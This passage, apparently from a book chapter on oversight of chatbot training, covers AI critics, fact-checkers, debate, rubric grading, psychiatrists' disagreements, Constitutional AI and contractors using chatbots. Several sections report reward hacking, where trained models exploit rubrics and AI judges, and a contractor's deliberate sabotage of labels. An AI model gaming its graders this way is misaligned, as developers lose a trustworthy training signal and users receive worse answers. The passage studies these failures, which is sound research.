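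To get errors with known locations, the researchers paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe them. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors and AI critics then reviewed the code. A third group of contractors rated whether each review had caught the planted bug, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. The AI critics caught substantially more bugs than the human reviewers.

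Raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to the contractors' 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT made by itself. The researchers thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the Python libraries and because some of the bugs were hard.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone, though more than unaided contractors.

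McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of these cases. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating.

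The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had already reported a problem. Critics also report nonexistent problems more often than people do, and may have led some contractors to report faults that weren't there. Still, the first raters had evidently approved hundreds of answers with real errors.

In a harder test, the critics did not significantly help contractors pick the working solution from two attempts at a difficult programming problem. The contractors had 20 minutes and worked without running the code. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get solutions to such hard problems, and a single critique didn't identify what was wrong with the bad ones.

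### Fact-checking with evidence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied 1,918 sentences from realistic answers by Google's Gemini models. High-quality raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. In the first experiment, 475 people from Prolific checked the sentences using their own online research, spending an average of about two and a half minutes on each sentence. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. Their majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

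The AI fact-checker answered each question 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching answers as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed new groups of judges different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Unaided judges were right 69.3% of the time. Judges who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right but significantly worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve. Accuracy improved significantly, to 73.3%, only when judges saw the search results and quotations that the AI had selected but not its conclusions. These judges did better when the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%)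 and no worse when it was wrong.

Combining the AI's verdicts with the majority verdicts of judges who had this evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But some of these judges had taken part before, and practice may explain part of the gain. In a later round, unaided judges from the same pool reached 82.7% on the full set. Showing judges the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. The later judges also took nearly twice as long per sentence on average, so the extra time, as well as practice, may explain part of their improvement.

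### A debate with human judges

In one version of the DeepMind experiment, a simple debate, judges saw two outputs from the fact-checker, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These judges were no more accurate than unaided judges, and significantly less accurate than judges who saw only the evidence. They didn't defer to the AI when it was wrong or benefit when it was right, and may have ignored the arguments.

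This was a weak test of the method Irving and his co-authors proposed. The model had not been trained to argue either side, neither side could respond to the other, and judges had twice as much text to read as in any other version. Jain and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In several of those experiments, the debaters had read a story that the judge had not. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is more encouraging, since debate did help its human judges.

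### When help removes the corrections

By 2026, AI systems were so accurate on many tests that researchers struggled to find any where people could improve the results. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than forty question sets and rejected several because AI already got about 96% right. They kept eight, with 3,957 items on subjects such as deception, unsafe plans and cultural knowledge. In July and August 2026, 416 people from Prolific judged the items for $15 per session of about an hour.

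Unaided panels of three were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The panels and the model often made different mistakes, so someone who could always tell which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0% of items.

The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, judges saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order. In the other, a Gemini model split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about, as a helper might in iterated amplification. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% and 64.5% respectively.

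These averages don't show that panels corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors when they saw its suggestions. Out of 1,000 items, Sonnet got about 347 wrong. Unaided panels answered 127 of those correctly, but panels that saw Sonnet's suggestions answered only about 71 correctly. The suggestions also helped panels on about 48 items that Sonnet had got right, which nearly offset the 56 lost corrections. But those 48 items are no use to a developer who already has Sonnet's answers and is asking people in order to catch its errors. The second kind of help had a similar effect. On a set of detailed unsafe plans, panels recognised the danger 89.7% of the time without help, and 81.2% or 84.9% with it.

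Shi and colleagues ran the conditions in separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the results. They also corrected an error in an early version of their software, which had discarded a quarter of the unaided judgments on one set of items because people had typed their answers in an unexpected format. That error alone accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on those items.

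### Research judges and production raters

The table gathers the main results. The times for the DeepMind experiments are averages.

| Experiment | Judges | Pay | Time per item | Help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues, assertive answers | Prolific participants | Over £13 an hour | Under 3 minutes per pair | Web search | Marked 2.2% as factually wrong; researchers marked 24.6% |
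| Wen and colleagues, reading | 35 teachers, writers, students and others | $3 if right, $1.50 if wrong | 3-minute limit | None | 57% to 59% right before training, 42% to 52% after |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | 10 students | $1 to $9 per verdict | 10-minute limit | Could run tests | 69% right before training, 54% after |
| McAleese and colleagues, code review | ChatGPT contractors | — | About 50 minutes | None | Caught fewer planted bugs than AI critics |
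| McAleese and colleagues, hard programs | ChatGPT contractors | — | 20-minute limit | AI critique | No significant gain |
| Jain and colleagues, all sentences | 475 Prolific participants | — | 2.4 minutes | Web search | 75.1% right; majority 80.6% |
| Jain and colleagues, uncertain sentences | About 72 Prolific participants per version | — | 4.2 minutes | None, evidence or debate | 69.3% right; 73.3% with evidence; no gain from debate |
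| Shi and colleagues, eight sets | 416 Prolific participants | $15 for about an hour | — | None, suggested answers or smaller questions | Panels 62.5%, 61.7% and 64.5% right |

Only OpenAI's experiment used people who were also training a commercial chatbot. The Prolific participants in 2026 earned the same $15 an hour as the median worker in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, but they worked for about an hour and had no reviewer to please. Wen's readers earned more for correct answers, whereas a production rater usually earns more by matching the reviewer. At three minutes a question, a reader who was always right would earn $60 an hour and one who was always wrong would earn $30.

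People who miss errors under good conditions will probably miss them under worse ones. If contractors with years of Python experience miss a planted bug after fifty minutes, they are unlikely to find it in five. But when crowdworkers overlook false claims in a three-minute check, we learn little about how a lung specialist with an hour would judge the emphysema answers.

The direction of the errors carries over to ordinary work better than the percentages do. Shi and colleagues chose items that AI often got wrong, and Wen's figures for accepted errors cover only wrong answers. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and raters accept 70% of its errors, they accept a wrong answer only 3.5% of the time. The DeepMind sentences are closer to ordinary work, and a single unpractised judge got about one in four of them wrong.

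Production raters also tend to compare two answers, whereas most of these judges assessed only one. A contradiction between the answers can alert a rater to an error, but not if both contain it. Raters on a long project may improve with practice, as the DeepMind judges seem to have done, but many projects end within days.

Some oversight research replaces the human judge with a program or a model. Wen's two simplest tests, for example, matched the judges' verdicts on programs almost as well as the judges matched one another (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between judges). That made the tests a reasonable substitute for those judges' assessments of programs. A substitute may respond quite differently to assistance, though, as the weaker AI judges did in the 2026 debate experiment.

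## Expert raters and written rubrics

AI developers' own products had a problem like the one in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Around the start of 2025, according to Dzieza, people in the industry began to worry that progress would stall, because chatbots that had learned from ratings sounded clever but weren't reliable enough for serious work.

Programming was an exception, since a computer can check whether code runs. No such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what counts as good work in their fields. An expert typically writes a task, an ideal answer and a rubric for grading other answers. Professionals also review AI-generated work and demonstrate how they approach problems, as Malone reported in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026).

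Mercor's recruits for this work include doctors, lawyers and social workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, the website that supplied the crowdworkers for several of the experiments above.

Having these experts compare answers is slow. When OpenAI did this for GDPval, a test of how well AI does professional work, each comparison took over an hour on average (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Even a small training run produces too many answers for that. In one experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training ran for 300 steps with eight answers to each of 64 prompts per step, for a total of 153,600 answers. At an hour each, grading them would take one person more than seventy years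 of full-time work. An expert can instead write a rubric in a few hours, and an AI model can then apply it to every answer.

### From checklist to reward

The AI model that applies the rubric, called the grader, decides whether each criterion holds, yes or no. Criteria with positive weights describe what an answer should contain, and those with negative weights describe faults. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula, which counts each weight as positive:

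reward = (weights of good features present + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all the weights)

Suppose a lung specialist writes a rubric for the emphysema question. A fuller answer makes the same points as the blunt one, recommends asking a doctor for help with quitting, and adds that the smoker's cough will probably ease within months. The last point is true because the airways become less irritated, even though the air sacs don't grow back.

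| Criterion | Weight | Blunt answer | Fuller answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the damage is permanent | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Says that quitting slows further damage | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Recommends a doctor's help with quitting | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Suggests that his lungs will get better | −4 | 4 (avoided) | 0 |
| Reward | | 13/16 = 0.81 | 12/16 = 0.75 |

The specialist wrote the last criterion to catch false hope and didn't consider that an answer might offer justified hope. The grader takes the sentence about the cough to suggest that the smoker's lungs will get better, so the fuller answer scores lower than the blunt one. A model trained on this rubric learns not to mention the cough, which might have been the smoker's best reason to quit.

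The specialist could fix the criterion by changing it to "claims that the air sacs will heal", but only after seeing an answer like this one. A rater who compares answers reacts to what the model wrote, whereas the author of a rubric has to anticipate what it will write.

### Who can overrule the expert

On Katya's first project at Mercor, writing each prompt with its ideal answer and rubric took hours, and other workers then reviewed all three.

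Longreads (2026) excerpts an account by Fowler, a screenwriter who typed her rubrics into an online database and queued on a 24-hour video call to discuss them with a reviewer. Between February and April 2026, four platforms hired her for a total of seven projects and dropped her from all of them.

A reviewer can send a rubric back, and the developer can reject the batch or change its requirements. The expert can argue with the reviewer but usually has no way to reach the developer.

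GDPval's review process was more careful. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants and required at least four years in the occupation. The experts it accepted averaged fourteen years, and their past employers included Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, the law firm White & Case and Massachusetts General Hospital. They wrote 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, based on their own past work. A task took a professional about seven hours on average.

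Every task went through at least three human reviews and an average of five. A generalist checked that it met the project's requirements, someone from the same occupation checked that it was realistic, and a third expert sent it back until it met OpenAI's standards. An AI model also screened the tasks, but the task writers could ignore its suggestions, while they had to address those of the human reviewers. OpenAI's researchers had picked these reviewers and continued to check the tasks they approved.

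OpenAI graded the results by comparison instead of using rubrics. Experts from the same occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by AI models, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about as often on much simpler tasks. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because GDPval counted a tie against a win as half an agreement. When OpenAI had other experts review work by its model GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's, they judged GPT-5's work better in 23% of their ratings.

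### Doctors applying the same criteria

OpenAI used rubrics for HealthBench, a test of medical answers. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and rubrics written by 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. To check the grading, OpenAI had physicians judge AI answers against a smaller set of 34 criteria that groups of doctors had agreed on.

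Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 doctors. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. They marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two doctors marking at random at that rate would disagree 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of the time. Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) is therefore only about 0.36.

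Few of the doctors were consistently strict or lenient. Differences between doctors accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and differences between criteria for 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. The odds that doctors disagreed were about two and a half times higher when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. A developer could reduce some disagreement by writing fuller questions, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

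*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, had two groups of physicians make the same 82,500 decisions. The groups agreed substantially but unevenly. Some of the larger disagreements were over plausible answers that only implied something important, such as when to go to hospital. A criterion such as "says when to seek emergency care" doesn't specify whether a hint counts. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same weakness in AI graders. About a third of the errors they analysed came from giving credit for things the answer had left unsaid.

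### Three psychiatrists

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, by researchers mostly at Stanford, tested whether experts give consistent labels in mental health, where a mistake can be fatal. The researchers wrote messages that people in distress might send to a chatbot, on subjects including suicide, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, and collected 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2.

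Three certified psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, two about potential harm and six about quality. The quality factors included correctness, empathy and "boundaries", meaning how clear the reply was about the limits of an AI. After training together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored the replies separately, using written descriptions of each score and without knowing which model had written each reply. They produced 8,640 scores, and each then gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes.

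The researchers measured reliability mainly with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The eight factors ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and all factors together scored 0.269. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range only to 0.223–0.556. On a second measure, which corrects for chance, boundaries scored −0.203, so the psychiatrists agreed less than chance would predict.

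The pattern of the scores suggests that these low figures came from psychiatrists applying different rules, rather than from carelessness or from replies that hardly differed in quality. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that Psychiatrist A gave a 4. C explained in the interview that only replies that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI, and not a professional, deserved a high score. For A, it was enough that a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C's rule accounts for nearly all of C's scores, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

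The interviews revealed wider differences in clinical principle. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and passed most that couldn't. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe reply could fail if it was so cold that they closed the chat. C stressed culture and circumstances, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another. The researchers concluded that the disagreement came from these principles and that more training wouldn't remove it.

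The evidence for this is strongest on boundaries, where the scores and the interviews match, and weaker elsewhere. No psychiatrist scored the same reply twice, so we don't know how consistent each one was, and people can find principles behind their scores after the fact. The psychiatrists disagreed only modestly more about replies on suicide than on ADHD, with average deviations of 0.598 and 0.461 points on a five-point scale. The paper also describes its harm scale inconsistently, so it is unclear whether C thought the replies were the most dangerous or the least. The study had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States.

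If a developer averages a 4 from A and a 2 from C, a reward model would learn a standard that neither psychiatrist holds. A stricter rubric could prevent this. If the instructions had required replies to mention that they come from an AI, the three would probably have agreed nearly every time, as raters with detailed guidelines did in the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues. But the rubric's author would then have decided the disagreement in C's favour.

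### Training on rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric of about 26 criteria. They had three leading models from different companies compare its answers with those of the original model. When these judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical questions. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%.

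The trained model's answers were more complete, by about one point on a seven-point scale, but they were less accurate, less relevant and nearly three points less concise. A likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics was on things an answer should contain and 8.6% was on faults it should avoid. Experts can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are similar, with 76.1% of the weight on things to include.

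The usual way of adding up points makes this worse, because the model can make up for missing the main point with routine advice. Suppose the lung specialist adds ten one-point criteria for things like exercise and vaccinations, raising the total weight to 26. An answer that covers everything except the fact that the damage is permanent now scores 21/26, or 0.81, while the blunt answer scores 13/26, or 0.50.

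*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, by researchers with ties to ByteDance, measured the effect of training a small model on medical rubrics. The model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the criteria that groups of physicians had agreed on, which the researchers kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question, one of which was not to bury the advice to get medical help.

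The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a specific item, such as a drug or a test, without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase.

Their remedy was to sort the criteria into a few groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of it. With the emphysema rubric, the three criteria about the smoker's lungs could form one group, with a weight of 13, and the criteria for practical advice another. The answer that leaves out the permanent damage would then fall from 0.81 to 0.50, the same score as the blunt one. In the experiment, the grouped rubrics also named a fault that would cancel each group's credit. They raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained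 model's 54.1. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out criteria at random during training, which makes it harder for a model to adapt to any one of them.

These results may not carry over fully to commercial training. The models were small, AI systems did the judging, and most of the training rubrics came from RubricHub, an automatically generated dataset. Rubrics also worked much better for some subjects than for others. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a model on writing tasks, judges without a rubric nearly always preferred the trained version.

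Neither experiment included a matching model trained on human comparisons, so they don't show which method is better. Comparisons also tend to favor style over substance, as Hosking and colleagues found with assertive answers. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality fell as the total rubric score rose. They got generally better answers by adding a signal of overall preference to recover qualities the rubric had left out. This suggests that overall judgments still contain information that experts' lists miss.

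### What expertise supplies

Experts have knowledge and time, two properties of the ideal overseer that ordinary rating lacks. A lung specialist knows that destroyed air sacs don't grow back, so a confidently worded answer won't persuade them otherwise. They may also have hours for a task, about as long as Christiano imagined Hugh spending on one action. But while Hugh would spend those hours on the action itself, the specialist spends them on the question, before the model has written most of its answers, and a quick AI grader judges each one.

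Expertise doesn't entitle anyone to decide how a chatbot should treat its users. In Coyne's terms, the specialist's view on the air sacs is evidence about a fact. Whether the smoker should hear it bluntly is a different sort of question, and the psychiatrists show that people with the same qualifications can give opposite answers to such questions. A developer that hires only psychiatrists like C gets a chatbot that keeps reminding people it is a machine, while one that hires psychiatrists like A gets a chatbot that rarely does. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* recommends asking experts to declare their principles before they start and disclosing whose principles a system reflects. It adds that patients and carers may have as good a claim to be heard as experts do.

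Experts also have to follow the client's specification. They often write the criteria and weights, which gives them more influence than a rater who only picks the better answer, but the developer chooses the questions, the reviewers and the rubrics it will accept. If a client's rule on warmth made a specialist's rubric misleading, the specialist could raise the problem with the reviewer or leave the project, but on a project like Katya's they wouldn't know which company to complain to.

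## Judgments supplied by AI systems

The AI grader that applies a specialist's rubric makes thousands of judgments that no person sees. Developers use AI judges to compare whole answers, a job they once gave to human raters. Some raters also let a chatbot do their work without telling anyone. A developer can test an AI judge that it chose, but it doesn't know which of its "human" labels came from a chatbot.

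### Constitutional AI

Anthropic developed the best-known method of training on AI judgments. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a chatbot that would decline harmful requests, without using any human labels about harm. They wrote short principles, sixteen for each of two stages of training, and called the collection a constitution.

In the first stage, a model corrects its own answers. The researchers started with a model that had been trained with human feedback only to be helpful, so it would help with almost anything. When a user asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then told it to point out anything harmful in its answer, and it replied that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They told it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against hacking. They repeated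 the critique and revision four times for each request, choosing a principle at random each time.

They did this with 182,831 requests designed to provoke a harmful answer. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them, and a model wrote the rest. They then trained another model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. The critiques were sometimes inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful. With larger models, leaving out the critique made little difference, so the reasons a model gives for a revision may not explain why the revision is better.

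The second stage works like RLHF with a model as the rater. The chatbot from the first stage writes two answers to each request. A separate model reads both answers and one of the principles, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". It answers A or B, and the researchers record the probability it gave to each letter. A probability of 70% for A corresponds to a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, between the two answers' scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. Using these probabilities as labels worked much better than recording only the winner.

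That principle would probably favour the gentle emphysema answer, while a principle about honesty would favour the blunt answer. The researchers drew a principle at random for each comparison, so the mix of principles determines how much each value counts. If twelve of the sixteen principles favoured gentleness, about three quarters of the labels on such pairs would too.

In some runs, the model reasoned step by step before choosing, and was then nearly always close to certain. Bai and his co-authors limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because without the limit the trained chatbot gave more extreme responses. Under this limit, even a near-certain choice counted for no more than six out of ten raters choosing the blunt answer.

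The reward model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels. The resulting chatbot almost never gave evasive replies, and crowdworkers judged it less harmful than one trained on human labels about harm.

The comparison favoured the new method, though. The older human labels came from workers whom Anthropic had asked simply to choose the more harmless answer, and they often chose replies like "I can't answer that". For the final test, Anthropic told workers from Surge AI to prefer answers that explained their objections, so the older chatbot was marked down for evasive replies that its raters had rewarded. But AI labels also have an advantage here, because a developer that changes its mind can edit a principle and generate new labels instead of paying people for another hundred thousand.

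Too much training made the chatbot harsh, or led it to add "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful requests. A chatbot can learn to exploit an AI judge's preferences, just as Wen's models learned to exploit people's preferences.

### Who writes the principles

Bai and his co-authors admitted that they had chosen their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. By January 2026 the constitution was more than 80 pages long. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) prefer explaining their reasons to listing rules, because they expect rules to generalise badly. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. The rule in the emphysema example, which penalises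 answers that don't mention a doctor, could have the same effect.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes how Claude models use the constitution to write conversations, write answers that fit its values, and rank possible answers, all of which Anthropic can use to train later models. When Claude ranks answers, it does a rater's job, with the constitution as its guidelines. Anthropic doesn't disclose what share of its comparisons come from Claude and what share from people.

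Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the document. Several Claude models commented on drafts and wrote some of the first-draft text, so a model that helps apply the principles may also have helped write them. The acknowledgements list sixteen outside commenters, including a Catholic bishop, a priest, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain and the philosopher Will MacAskill. Anthropic chose these commenters and decided which of their suggestions to accept.

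More people write OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have contributed text, anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The public can also send comments, which OpenAI says have led to many changes. The company writes the Spec mainly for people to read, whereas Askell and her colleagues wrote theirs primarily for Claude.

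OpenAI also argues that better models will still need such documents. A very capable model can work out the right answer to a maths problem, but intelligence doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide what that meant, and nobody outside could debate the decision. Likewise, without a rule about bluntness, an AI judge will still choose between the emphysema answers, using whatever preference it picked up in training.

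OpenAI built an AI judge called the Model Spec Ranker for its 2025 survey of the public. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, and the ranker ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. They agreed least about political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience.

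OpenAI then used a model to propose amendments to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker's judgments closer to the participants'. A researcher also read the responses and proposed amendments by hand. In one conversation, the researcher could tell that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. The researcher's method would be too slow for a much larger survey. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether either set of amendments matched what they had meant.

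### Checking an AI judge

To calibrate an AI judge, a developer compares its verdicts with more trusted labels, then adjusts the judge's instructions or discounts its confidence. A well-calibrated judge is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. Bai and his co-authors tested theirs on 438 pairs of answers written by Anthropic's researchers, who considered one answer in each pair better. Models had already passed 90% accuracy on the 221 older pairs, so the researchers added 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. The judge's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and the largest models, which date from 2022 and are much weaker than today's, were approaching the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

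In a similar check for OpenAI's GDPval, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between two experts. Together with the ranker's 80%, this suggests that an AI judge often agrees with a person about as well as another person would. The tasks differ too much to say which judge is better.

AI judges also have biases unrelated to quality. Some tend to favour whichever answer comes first, and some favour longer answers or text that resembles their own. A developer can handle the first bias by asking twice with the order reversed and discarding verdicts that change. This doesn't correct the other two, because reversing the order changes neither the length of the answers nor their resemblance to the judge's own writing. A preference for similar text matters most when a company uses one of its models to judge the next. The choice of judge also matters, as OpenAI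 warns that different models would interpret the same Spec differently.

The people who check AI judges can work slowly because they need only a small set of labels. With 438 pairs and agreement of about 75%, the margin of error is roughly four percentage points. A careful person spending an hour on each pair would need 438 hours, or about eleven weeks of full-time work. An hour per pair is much closer to the time Christiano gave Hugh than any developer could manage for all its training labels.

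However, if only 20 of the pairs concerned medicine, the margin of error for medicine would be about 19 points. A developer would need more pairs in areas where mistakes are dangerous, and would have to keep sampling the judge's verdicts as the trained model changes. Some of the sample has to be random, because checking only the verdicts on which the judge was unsure would miss its confident mistakes.

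### Contractors who use chatbots

Developers accept judgments from AI, but vendors dismiss raters for supplying them because developers pay raters for judgments that don't come from a model. A developer can run its own AI judge for much less than a rater costs, with instructions it has written and tested.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. One said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that it was the quickest way to lose the job. Another admitted to using it and shared an apparent termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. This contractor felt no joy in the work and had "needed a little boost". Raters also have a financial motive when a vendor pays a fixed sum per task, since a chatbot can shorten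 the task.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, whose spokesperson told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies reported sometimes choosing at random, or deliberately picking the worst answer, to sabotage the training. Random choices only dilute the other labels, but a deliberately reversed label cancels out a correct one. Gold items could catch both unless the contractor recognised them.

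Researchers have measured AI use mostly among people who answer surveys or write short texts for them. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* identified differences between human-written and chatbot-written summaries, then looked for the same differences in new work. The paper is now mainly of historical interest because chatbots and people's habits have changed since 2023.

| Source | Who did the work | Estimated AI use |
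|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) | Mechanical Turk workers summarising text | 33% to 46% |
| *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) | Participants in one laboratory's online studies | Up to 45% of submissions |
| Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts* | 250 survey responses across platforms | Under 10% on Prolific, over 80% on Mechanical Turk |
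| Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* | About 4,800 responses from twelve survey companies | Under 1% |
| Retraction Watch | 400 responses from a thirteenth company | About 16% |

The estimates depend heavily on where the workers come from. The thirteenth company in the last row produced about 64 suspicious responses, more than the other twelve put together. Prolific funded that study, built its detector, and sells access to human participants, so it benefits from a low figure. However, Xu and Malkin also found little AI use on Prolific.

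*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* cites an experiment in which up to 24% of participants used AI after being asked not to. According to an article from Stanford's business school, Prolific participants who were new to the site, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to say they had used AI to help them write. If raters follow a similar pattern, a developer who hired a representative panel would lose more of some groups' opinions than of others'.

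None of these studies looked at professional raters who compare answers for a vendor. Those raters risk losing a larger income, and some work under monitoring software, both of which should discourage chatbot use. But they also spend all day on tasks that a chatbot can do in seconds, which may encourage it.

### How vendors look for it

Some AI-written answers are easy to spot. One supposed participant wrote in an open-ended survey answer that it didn't experience confusion "in the same way humans do". Most are harder to detect, and *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* points out that classifiers, behavioural clues and people's own admissions give different estimates of how common AI use is.

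On the OpenAI projects, reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation such as too many dashes, and suspiciously quick work. According to a document Cox obtained, they may not use GPTZero or any other detection tool, because such tools "are not reliable". They also may not use AI, even for grammar or translation. The document instructs them to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and not to tell raters what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide their AI use. In Slack channels, reviewers and raters post examples and ask one another whether the examples are AI-generated. One contractor said the answer is usually yes, but nobody in the channel can check.

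The share of accusations that are wrong depends on how many raters use a chatbot. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 raters do, and that reviewers catch 80% of them but also suspect 5% of honest raters. They would accuse 80 users and 45 honest people, so more than a third of the accusations would be wrong. If 400 raters used one, the reviewers would accuse 320 users and 30 honest people, and fewer than one accusation in ten would be wrong. A vendor therefore can't know how reliable its dismissals are without knowing how common chatbot use is, and its estimate of that comes from the same reviewers. Because reviewers withhold their reasons, a wrongly accused rater has little to argue against.

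Most of these clues appear only in written work, such as prompts, rubrics and explanations. A rater who pastes two answers into a chatbot and clicks on the one it picks leaves no prose to inspect. Unless the vendor records the screen, the main clue is the time taken, which the rater can disguise by waiting before clicking. More preference labels could come from chatbots than anyone has detected.

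### When the check is also a chatbot

A developer normally tests an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with raters. If some of those raters used chatbots, the test partly compares one model with another. When a fraction f of the labels comes from chatbots,

measured agreement = (1 − f) × agreement with people + f × agreement with chatbots

Suppose that two raters who do their own work agree 73% of the time, a typical rate in earlier experiments. An AI judge agrees with these raters only 70% of the time, but it agrees with the chatbots that other raters use 95% of the time because they are similar models. If 30% of the labels come from chatbots, the judge's measured agreement is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 95%, or 77.5%, which is higher than the 73% agreement between people.

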